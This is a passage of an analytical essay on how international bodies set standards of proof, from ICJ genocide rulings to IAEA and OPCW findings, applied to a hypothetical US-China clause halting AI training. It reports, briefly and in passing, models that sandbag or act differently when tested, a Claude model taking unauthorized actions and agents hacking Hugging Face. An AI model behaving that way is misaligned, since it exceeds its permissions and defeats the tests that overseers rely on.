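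Serbia had also withheld parts of the minutes of its top defence council. Bosnia asked the Court to shift the burden of proof to Serbia in response, but the Court refused. An accused state could therefore withhold documents without having to prove its innocence.

Bills's survey of the case law gives a rough scale:

| Dispute | Evidence the judges asked for |
|---|---|
| Genocide (*Bosnia v. Serbia*) | "Fully conclusive" |
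| Use of force (*Oil Platforms*) | "Conclusive" |
| Use of force (*Congo v. Uganda*, 2005) | "Convincing" |
| Location of a border | Enough to make one option the most plausible |

The two middle rows concern similar accusations, so the scale is only approximate. Bills attributes the pattern mainly to the judges' sensitivity to the interests of the states before them. The judges are cautious when a finding would badly damage a state's reputation and more flexible when less is at stake.

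### The same words, a different result

Until November 2026, the "fully conclusive" standard had never produced a finding that a state committed genocide. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) argued in May that the Court's rules of evidence were "structurally designed" to make such findings rare. On 19 November, the judges ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority whom its army drove out in 2017.

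The official standard had not changed. In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic writes that the judges again required fully conclusive evidence and tied the necessary certainty to the seriousness of the charge. Because they were inferring the army's intent from its conduct, an intent to destroy the group also had to be the only reasonable inference. The six dissenters accused the majority of keeping the old wording while weighing the evidence more flexibly. In *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Milanovic agrees that the Court's fact-finding had become more flexible, though he thinks reasonable people could disagree about whether this was justified. Klamberg writes in *The Only Reasonable Inference* (2026) that the judges agreed the intent to destroy did not have to be the army's only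 intent, but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed.

Even a written standard leaves a lot of power with the people who apply it. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) has 54 paragraphs on questions of proof. One covers the standard of proof, and 49 cover how much weight to give particular kinds of evidence.

Some of that evidence came from bodies that had used other standards. A UN fact-finding mission had worked to "reasonable grounds to believe", so the judges treated its conclusions with some caution, although they considered its methods rigorous. They gave considerable weight to evidence that a second UN body had collected to the criminal standard. A court asked to enforce a halt might likewise decide that a testing institute's finding met the institute's own standard of proof but not the court's.

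If a dispute over a halt clause that did not say what counts as proof came before this Court, the accusing state would probably bear the burden of proof. The accused state would have no duty to prove that its model was safe, but it would have to choose between explaining the evidence and risking an adverse inference, which Just Security, discussing Myanmar's defence, calls "a tactical choice". The judges might also demand very strong proof because the accusation was so serious. A decent argument against that is that the Court developed its scale for accusations of wrongdoing, and a dangerous capability need not be anybody's fault. The treaty text wouldn't settle that argument, and the Court is slow. The Gambia brought its case in November 2019 and waited seven years for judgment. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so they would also have to agree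 to let it hear the dispute.

### "Not able to verify"

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. Under the standard agreement, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors may report a country to the UN Security Council without proof that anyone has diverted material to weapons. The Board only has to find that the agency is "not able to verify" that nobody has.

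Suppose a country's records list 100 kilograms of uranium and inspectors can find only 90. The agency only has to show that it can't account for the missing 10 kilograms, not that they went into a weapons programme. Doubt therefore counts against the inspected country, which is the party most likely to know where the uranium went.

The agreement still contains no standard of proof in the usual sense. Inspectors are never completely certain that nothing is missing, and the text doesn't specify how much confidence is enough. The Board must consider how much assurance inspections have already provided and give the country every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The Board "may" then act, but does not have to.

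The IAEA's Board of Governors has used its freedom to decide what counts as non-compliance. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium, part of it to 77 per cent. The Board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding of non-compliance. South Korea had cooperated and the quantities were very small. Those are good reasons for leniency, but the country was also an American ally.

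The Board took a harder line on Iran in June 2025. The inspectors had found uranium particles at undeclared sites and had asked about them for years. They concluded that three of the sites had belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment from it at one of them until 2018. The agency could not determine whether the uranium had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or hidden. In the resolution of 12 June, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board made two separate findings:

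- Iran's "many failures" to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.
- The agency was not able to verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons.

Neither finding required the Board to conclude that Iran was building a bomb. Nineteen members voted in favour, three (China, Russia and Burkina Faso) voted against and 11 abstained, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Jones (2025) reported in *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations* that it was the first such condemnation of Iran in almost two decades. No member of the Board has a veto, so Russia and China could not stop it.

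The Board then put off deciding when to report to the Security Council and what the report would contain. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities the following day. That November the Board urged Iran to readmit inspectors fully and account for its enriched uranium, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on resuming inspections (Davenport (2025), *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A resolution of 10 June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), repeated that the agency was not able to verify, but again did not settle when to report. The Board made the referral only in September, fifteen months after the original finding. A low standard of proof doesn't guarantee quick action when the body that makes the finding can postpone the consequence.

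By 2026 the test had another problem, because Iran had kept inspectors away from its declared uranium since the attacks. "Not able to verify" was accurate, but it applies both to a country that is hiding uranium and to one that is refusing inspectors after an attack.

Under a halt clause with a test modelled on the IAEA's, training would stop if inspectors could not establish that a model lacked a dangerous capability. Developers would have a strong reason to cooperate, because secrecy would count against them. But the drafters would have to write the test into the clause. If the text refers only to a capability that somebody "finds", a developer's government can fairly argue that training may continue while there is doubt.

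### How the chemical weapons investigators chose their standard

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, had to choose a standard of proof under much more pressure. The convention allows investigations of alleged chemical attacks but does not specify how much evidence investigators need before naming a culprit.

In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW body to identify who was using chemical weapons in the Syrian civil war. The body devised its own grades of evidence, from "sufficient" through "substantial" to "overwhelming". After it blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate in November 2017. The following June, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, where nobody has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to give the job to the OPCW's own staff. They told the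 staff to identify the perpetrators but set no standard of proof.

The new Investigation and Identification Team chose "reasonable grounds to believe" as its standard of proof, citing the practice of other international fact-finding bodies. The choice was practical because the Syrian government refused to cooperate and the team could not compel anybody to testify or hand over documents. The team also stressed that it was not a court and was not deciding anyone's criminal guilt. In April 2020 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

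In April 2021 the members responded to the finding by suspending Syria's voting rights in the organisation, by 87 votes to 15. It was the first time they had done this to any member. Syria and Russia rejected the team's conclusions and disputed the team's right to exist. The penalty was mild, and governments had approved it in a separate vote, so it's hard to know whether they would have accepted "reasonable grounds" as the basis for a harsher one.

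If a halt clause did not set a standard of proof, inspectors would probably do what the OPCW team did and borrow the standard that earlier investigators had used. That standard is near the bottom of the usual range, so the halt would be fairly easy to trigger. The accused government would learn after a finding against it that it had in effect agreed to this standard, and it would have some reason to complain that it had never consented.

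### Counting votes instead of weighing evidence

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty avoids the issue by having governments vote. If the treaty comes into force, any member will be able to request an inspection on another's territory and support the request with data from the treaty's monitoring stations or its own satellites and sensors, but not from espionage. The 51 members of an Executive Council then have 96 hours to decide, and the inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 vote for it. The treaty doesn't require them to find that an explosion was probable, or even that there are reasonable grounds to suspect one, so a government could vote yes because the seismic data convinced it or because it dislikes the accused.

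Negotiators fought over how many Council votes an inspection should need. The United States wanted inspections to proceed unless the Council voted to stop them, while China wanted the Council to approve each one by a large majority. An earlier draft required a simple majority of 26 votes, and the chairman raised this to 30 in August 1996 to meet China's objections. The two governments could bargain more easily over a number of votes than over how certain the evidence had to be.

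The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar kind of inspection, known as a challenge inspection, with the opposite voting rule:

| | Test ban inspection | Chemical weapons challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Executive Council | 51 | 41 |
| Time to decide | 96 hours | 12 hours |
| Votes needed | 30 in favour, to start it | Three-quarters (31) against, to stop it |
| Whom an abstention helps | The accused state | The accusing state |

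These rules could easily produce different results with the same evidence and the same governments. If 20 governments supported an inspection, 10 opposed it and the rest abstained, it would fail under the test ban treaty and proceed under the chemical convention. But a permissive voting rule doesn't ensure that inspections take place. No state requested a challenge inspection in the chemical convention's first 25 years. Governments may have worried about retaliation, or about what would happen if the inspectors found nothing.

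The test ban treaty partly makes up for the missing standard of proof by discouraging weak accusations. If the Council decides that a request was frivolous or abusive, it can charge the accusing state for the preparations and suspend that state's right to request inspections. The Council must vote to start an inspection, but after the inspectors send a progress report, due within 25 days, the inspection continues unless a majority of the Council votes to end it.

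A vote would give a halt agreement a clear answer within days, even if its members still disagreed about the evidence. But voting suits inspections better than halts. The vote in the test ban treaty only decides whether to send inspectors, and a mistake wastes a few weeks. Governments still have to decide afterwards whether a violation took place, and some of them also dispute what counts as a nuclear explosion. A vote to halt training would impose the main burden immediately. Voting also needs a reasonably large membership, since with only two members each has a veto.

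### When the accuser grades its own evidence

Governments also make findings without any international body. US law requires the executive branch to report to Congress every year on whether other countries are keeping their arms control promises. No treaty sets a standard of proof for these reports, so American officials have developed their own vocabulary.

In its January 1984 report, the Reagan administration called the Soviet encryption of missile data a violation. It called the testing of a new missile, the SS-25, a "probable violation", and judged that some underground nuclear tests had likely exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. It said the radar near Krasnoyarsk "almost certainly" broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A year later, with construction further along, the administration dropped "almost certainly". More recent reports make similar distinctions. In 2020 the State Department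 stated flatly that Russia had carried out experiments that released nuclear energy, but wrote that activity at China's test site raised "concerns".

Unlike a plain verdict, a graded one shows readers that officials are less sure of some accusations than others, and it lets an administration raise a suspicion early without overstating it. But the grades have no fixed numerical meaning. A "probable violation" might mean that officials doubt the facts or that they are unsure how the treaty applies to those facts. Outsiders usually can't check, because much of the evidence is secret.

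American officials said that Soviet underground tests had likely violated the treaty, but the measurements did not really support that finding. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, reviewed the seismic data and concluded that they were consistent with Soviet compliance. The officials' error fit the administration's distrust of Moscow, though the science of estimating the size of explosions from seismic waves was also still improving.

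If a halt clause set no standard of proof and named no judge, each government could produce reports like these about the other's AI models. The clause wouldn't establish whether a finding of "probable" was enough to require a halt in training. The accusing government would have an incentive to say it was, and the accused government could cite the same word as an admission of doubt.

### Two parties and no referee

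The United States and the Soviet Union could argue about such findings in the Standing Consultative Commission, which they set up under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Their delegations met in private in Geneva at least twice a year, and either side could raise a suspicion, ask for information or propose a clarification. The Commission needed both countries' agreement to do anything and had no outside member to break a tie, so an accusation was in effect proved only when the accused country accepted it.

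This worked better than it sounds, at least in the 1970s. In 1976 the Soviet delegation admitted that the Soviet Union had missed a deadline for dismantling 41 old missile launchers and promised to catch up. The Soviet side complained that shelters the Americans had put over missile silos during building work blocked the view of satellites. The United States insisted that the shelters were legal but eventually made them smaller. American officials objected to Soviet tests of an air-defence radar that might have been practice for shooting down missiles, and the tests stopped soon afterwards.

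In these cases the accused government could easily change its behaviour without admitting a violation, and both governments wanted to keep the treaties. They didn't have to agree on a standard of proof because they weren't really trying to decide whether a violation had occurred. Privacy also helped, since neither side had to back down in public.

The Commission had much less success in the 1980s with disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar and encrypted missile data. Conceding would have meant demolishing an expensive installation or giving up secrets about new weapons. Each government kept its own reading of the treaties and the evidence. Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, called the Commission an "Orwellian memory hole" in 1985. The Soviet foreign minister eventually made his government's admission about the radar outside the Commission.

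An agreement between only the United States and China would probably look most like this arrangement. If its halt clause did not define proof, a private commission could still settle cases with an easy remedy, such as rerunning a test or answering questions about a model's training. Halting a company's most advanced training run would be at least as great a sacrifice as demolishing a radar. Unless the text also had something like the Iran deal's snapback, which turned a deadlock into a decision, the training would continue if the two countries disagreed about the evidence.

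## How would an unstated standard of proof affect an AI training halt?

Two governments can look at the same test result, reason honestly and still disagree about whether a halt is due. The sample halt clause requires each party to stop its large training runs if a model "is found" to have a listed capability, without specifying who makes the finding or how much evidence it takes. If two states had signed it, events might go like this:

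1. A testing institute reports that a new model has passed a test for one of the listed capabilities.
2. Each government estimates how likely it is that the model really has the capability.
3. Each government decides whether that is likely enough to justify a halt.
4. One government announces that the halt has begun, and the other replies that nobody has found anything yet.
5. They argue. Training continues in the meantime, because the second government hasn't ordered its companies to stop.

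The clause leaves each government to decide both step 2, which is a judgement about the model, and step 3, which depends on how bad a mistake would be.

### When is a halt worth its cost?

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, F the loss from a needless halt, and M the loss from missing a real danger.

- If a government halts training, it has made a mistake only if the model is safe. The expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
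- If it lets training continue, it has made a mistake only if the model is dangerous. The expected cost is p × M.

Halting is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, so the government should want a halt when:

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold depends only on how bad missing a danger is compared with halting needlessly. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50 per cent.

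This version assumes that a correct decision does no harm. The game theorist Barry O'Neill gives a more general version in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (1991), for a government deciding whether to accuse another of breaking an arms treaty. The government assigns a value to each of the four possible outcomes (a true accusation, a false accusation, a missed violation and justified silence) and makes the accusation if that has a higher expected value than staying silent.

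By the same rule, any standard of proof implies a view about how bad a needless halt is compared with a missed danger. A court that wanted to be 95 per cent sure before it ordered a halt would be treating a needless halt as 19 times as bad as a missed danger (0.95 ÷ 0.05). That standard is hard to defend in a clause meant to prevent a catastrophe, though it makes sense before a court declares a state guilty of genocide. At the other extreme, someone who thinks a missed danger could kill everyone will have a threshold close to zero, and will probably want to halt before any test results arrive. A trigger clause is mainly useful to governments whose thresholds fall between these extremes.

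### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose both governments think, before any testing, that 10 per cent of models like this one are dangerous. The test flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 safe ones. That makes 170 flagged models, so a flagged model has a 47 per cent chance of being dangerous. The figure is lower than many people would expect from a fairly good test, because safe models are so much more common.

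Now suppose the two states weigh the costs differently:

| | Cost of a needless halt (F) | Cost of a missed danger (M) | Wants to halt above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious state | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Reluctant state | 60 | 40 | 60% |

At 47 per cent, the cautious state wants to halt and the reluctant one doesn't. They agree completely about the evidence, so studying the test report more closely won't settle whether to halt. They could expect different losses from a halt for ordinary reasons. A state whose companies have few training runs above the size limit loses little, while a state that expects its lead in AI to be decisive thinks it would lose a great deal.

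The cautious state can stop its own companies but not the other state's, so a joint halt begins only when the more reluctant government is satisfied. If the text states no standard of proof and there is no referee, the working standard is therefore the higher of the two governments' thresholds, here 60 per cent. It could easily be higher still, because nobody can check how much a government privately thinks it would lose from a halt, and one that wants to keep training can always claim to need more proof. If the text let either state trigger the joint halt alone, as the Iran deal's snapback did for sanctions, the lower threshold of 20 per cent would apply instead.

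A second test could settle whether to halt. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first test's. It flags 64 of the 80 dangerous models that the first test flagged, but only 9 of the 90 safe ones. A model that both tests flag then has a 64/73, or 88 per cent, probability of being dangerous, and both states want to halt.

Real tests are often not independent. If both institutes take their questions from the same published biology papers, a safe model that has memorised those papers may score well on both tests without being able to help anyone in a laboratory. Suppose the second test flags 72 of the 80 dangerous models and 54 of the 90 safe ones, instead of 9. The probability that a model flagged by both tests is dangerous is then only 72/126, or 57 per cent. If the second test makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the probability stays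 at 47 per cent.

### What a stated standard would change

Suppose the treaty required a halt whenever danger was more likely than not:

| Evidence | Probability of danger | Cautious state wants | Reluctant state wants | A 50% standard requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 10% | Training | Training | Training |
| One positive result | 47% | Halt | Training | Training |
| Two positives, shared flaw | 57% | Halt | Training | Halt |
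| Two positives, independent | 88% | Halt | Halt | Halt |

The standard matters only in the two middle rows, where the states disagree. After one positive result, the cautious state can no longer claim that the halt has begun. After two positive results that share a flaw, the reluctant state has to halt. Both governments also know the rule before the first result arrives, so the institutes can prepare a second test of a different kind.

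But a percentage settles only step 3, and the table assumes that the states agree on step 2. If the reluctant state had started from a 2 per cent chance of danger and the cautious state from 30 per cent, one positive result would raise their estimates to 14 and 77 per cent, and they would disagree about whether the evidence met the 50 per cent standard. O'Neill points out that relying on earlier beliefs in this way isn't irrational prejudice, because those beliefs may come from real experience of the other side.

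Disagreements about facts are common in arms control. O'Neill compared the Reagan administration's allegations of 12 Soviet violations with the Arms Control Association's replies. Six of the disputes were mainly about the facts, and only two were mainly about what the treaties meant. A stated standard of proof is therefore much more useful if the treaty also names somebody to estimate the probability that a violation occurred.

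### Better tests can leave more doubt

O'Neill's model is a reason to doubt that good tests will give clear answers and make arguments about proof unnecessary. Negotiators might leave the standard open until testing improves in the hope that they will. O'Neill developed the model in response to American officials who had demanded verification that would produce unambiguous evidence of Soviet compliance. In the model, ambiguity means uncertainty about facts, not unclear treaty language.

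In the model, one state decides whether to cheat on a treaty, knowing how much it would gain. A second state, the observer, has only a rough idea of that gain. The observer sees a test signal of "guilty" or "innocent" and decides whether to accuse. Each state knows how good the test is and chooses its best strategy given what the other will do. O'Neill compares two tests:

| | Original test | Improved test |
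|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged as "guilty" | 30% | 76% |
| Innocent behaviour flagged as "guilty" | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the other state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of a violation after a "guilty" signal | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of a violation after an "innocent" signal | 50% | 3% |

The improved test is better in every technical respect, and cheating falls by more than three-quarters. Yet a "guilty" signal now leaves the observer completely unsure whether the state cheated. A state that knows the test is good will rarely dare to cheat, so the observer has good reason to suspect that a "guilty" signal is false. In this example, the observer considers a false accusation exactly as bad as a missed violation, so its threshold is a 50 per cent probability of cheating, which is exactly the probability after a "guilty" signal.

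O'Neill also gives an example in which a better test slightly increases cheating, from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. The test improves mostly by avoiding false alarms. The observer responds by accusing less readily, and the other state takes slightly more risk.

The argument applies only partly to AI. It depends on deterrence, and a model may develop a dangerous capability that its makers never wanted. Where developers have no real control over whether the capability appears, a better test gives clearer evidence. O'Neill's effect should appear where developers can choose, for instance, whether to train on weapons-related material. There, positive results would become rarer and harder to believe as testing improved. A standard written as a degree of certainty could then become harder to meet, and persistent doubt about positive results wouldn't show that the agreement was failing.

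### When fixing one problem worsens another

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, describes a related difficulty. The example is an agreement under which the United States and China must declare very large training runs and let monitors check them. Daley argues that the problems of verification feed each other:

1. The data that shows whether a computing centre is obeying the rules can also reveal how a company trains its models, or how fast a country could mobilise its computing power.
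2. Governments that fear this kind of spying restrict what monitors can see.
3. The restrictions leave more doubt about compliance.
4. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to the doubt and demand stricter verification.
5. Stricter verification requires more access, which makes the fear of spying worse.

Better technology can speed up this cycle. AI tools that detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from data that looked harmless when a state handed it over. As a result, better monitoring tools can make governments less willing to accept monitoring.

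Daley's account of step 4 bears most directly on the standard of proof. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not findings from seismology. If a treaty doesn't specify how much doubt is acceptable, opponents can raise their demands whenever the monitors meet the last one. Daley wants the parties to make this harder by stating the remaining uncertainty explicitly. The article doesn't measure how strong the cycle would be, and its support comes mostly from nuclear history, but each step is plausible.

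Daley also warns that a system that detects a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". The same applies if an argument over proof lasts that long. The full snapback procedure for Iran could take about 65 days. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but referred it to the Security Council only in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called even a six-week delay in training "substantial", according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), because he said American companies are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

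### What testers can establish

The worked example used a test with known error rates. Seismologists can estimate the error rates of their tests from records of real explosions and earthquakes, but AI testers have no comparable set of models known to be capable of causing a catastrophe. For an AI test, the example's figures of 80 and 10 per cent would in practice be guesses.

Experts recognised the problem in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which collected 166 responses in autumn 2024. Respondents generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold and that governments should be able to enforce it. They also agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk were lacking and that the limits of model testing made capability thresholds hard to apply. They did not reach a consensus on how to justify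 any particular threshold. These answers are now two years old, and the large number of questions about thresholds may have made respondents more inclined to favour them.

More recently, Anthropic (2026), which has tried to follow if-then commitments itself, reported that its preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

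The company had a motive to stress this ambiguity, since it was explaining why it had loosened its commitments. But its account fits the expected gap between quick tests and slow ones. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which makes a reassuring result less reliable.

Even the definition of a capability can be unstable. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could automate AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set it at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The company revised this in April and again in July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July text, has two alternative tests:

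- Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress is running, or will soon run, at double its earlier rate, and it is plausible that automated research accounts for much of the increase.

In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that steady overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

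A figure published that autumn shows how easily two governments could disagree about such a test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to AI itself. The second test is similar, but it covers AI capabilities as a whole, and its baseline is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research. METR's estimate alone doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. A cautious government might still call it reasonable grounds for a halt, while a reluctant one would point to the differences.

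States would face further problems in testing each other's models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists three: making sure that the model under test is the real one, protecting both sides' secrets, and making sure that the test works. Secure chips that run only code both sides have approved could help with the first two, though current chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state. They would not help with the third, because a test can measure the wrong thing on any hardware.

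### Acting on a risk that nobody could rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used before. They were meant to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop thieves from copying it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these safeguards. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wasn't claiming to know the model was risky, but "we can't rule it out".

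This standard of proof was very low, and the burden of proof was on the developer. Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not shown that the model was far enough below it. The IAEA's "not able to verify" test is similar, since doubt counts against the party under inspection. Anthropic had concluded that the evidence for its previous model was good enough to do without the stronger safeguards.

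The case shows that an organisation can act on weak evidence before resolving the scientific dispute. But Anthropic was deciding on safeguards, not on a halt. The new measures included software that blocks dangerous questions and answers, which used a moderate amount of computing power, and the model still went on sale. The company could also remove the measures if later tests were reassuring. If a needless precaution is a loss of 5 and a missed danger is a loss of 95, the halting rule gives a threshold of 5 per cent. Needlessly stopping all large training runs would be a far greater loss, so the same people could reasonably ask for stronger evidence before halting.

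Anthropic later found that its caution didn't persuade others. It wrote in February 2026 that its internal uncertainty gave it a weak case when it asked the rest of the industry, or governments, to act. Evidence that justifies a company's own precautions may be too weak to make a competitor adopt them.

### Company promises to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this meant pausing development if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

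Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations. In one, it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up. In another, it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own measures are weaker than theirs.

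These promises set a vague standard of proof, and they require evidence about competitors as well as the model. In 2025 Anthropic had to add safeguards if there was doubt about a model, but under the new policy its promise to delay doesn't apply if there is doubt about its rivals. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. It has since replaced that version with version 3.4, which it still listed as current in December.

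Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for several weeks. OpenAI committed to pausing its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

At the end of November, Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the training delay, and that he would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January.

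The companies decided for themselves when to stop and what would be enough to start again. Their pauses are good evidence that developers can interrupt expensive work at short notice, but weak evidence about whether a government would do so because a rival told it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would also need a standard of proof.

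### Objections to stating a standard

States and developers can game a written standard. In the worked example, one positive result leaves the probability at 47 per cent, just below the 50 per cent line, so a reluctant state would have a reason to prevent a second test. Developers could also train a model to do badly on a test they know is coming. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

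This is a serious objection, though much of it applies to the choice of tests and not to the standard. A government can also game an unstated standard by waiting for the result and then deciding how much proof it needs. The standard itself does create the incentive to avoid a second test. To remove that incentive, the drafters would have to require more testing after a positive result or count a state's refusal against it.

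A standard can also turn out to be wrong as tests change. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because its most accurate ones changed often. A company can rewrite its policy in a few months, as Anthropic did repeatedly in 2026, but amending a treaty usually takes much longer. This is a strong argument against writing a particular test and passing score into the treaty, but a weaker one against a general standard such as "more likely than not", which can stay the same while the tests improve. Even then, O'Neill's model suggests that the same standard could become harder or easier to meet as developers respond to better tests.

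The last objection is that a state can refuse to halt. The worked example suggests that a stated standard would still make a difference when refusing gains the state little. At a 57 per cent probability of danger, the reluctant state expects to lose about 23 units by continuing (0.57 × 40) and about 26 by halting (0.43 × 60). Refusing saves it roughly 3 units, so even a small penalty for openly breaking the treaty would change its decision. Under the silent clause, it could refuse and still claim to be complying, which would make any penalty harder to justify.

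A state that expects a decisive advantage from AI would need a much larger penalty to make it halt. If it put the loss from a needless halt at 400 units, halting would have an expected loss of about 171, and refusing would reduce that by nearly 150. O'Neill notes a similar difficulty with announcing in advance how much evidence will lead to an accusation. The announcement can deter cheating, but once the evidence reaches that level, the government may prefer to stay silent unless something forces it to make the accusation.

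When Anthropic floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI in June 2026, it said that the leading developers would all have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A government deciding whether to halt also needs evidence that its rival has stopped, which a standard of proof for dangerous capabilities would not provide.

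## Would leaving the standard unstated bring the United States and China to sign?

The United States and China have no agreement to halt or limit AI training. In 2026 they agreed on a dialogue about AI, a channel for reporting incidents and, according to the American government, a principle about AI in warfare. The published texts are short and define almost nothing, so they are evidence of what the two governments will accept when terms are left undefined.

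### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement and no specific project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the mismatch between Washington's technical experts and Beijing's political and foreign policy officials, which caused the discussion to drift towards politics and trade.

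President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping revived the idea when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no agenda or date. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described a fairly narrow goal of agreeing on good practices for keeping the most capable models away from "non-state actors". The two sides held a first session in September during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

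Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which each government published its own account of the results. The American one is a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese one filled a single page and was "light on details", as Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, put it. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Put side by side, the accounts look like this:

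| | American wording | Chinese wording | What both leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits | The agenda and who takes part |
| Channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | What counts as an incident, and what must follow a warning |
| Human control (November) | No "major military actions" by AI alone | AI must stay "under human control" | How much a human must do, and which actions are "major" |

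The United States and China have not settled on a name for the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but the Chinese text says "AI" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference is harmless in a press statement, but in a treaty that limited training, one party could argue that "super intelligence" meant all AI, and the other that it meant only systems more capable than people.

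### An incident channel without a definition of "incident"

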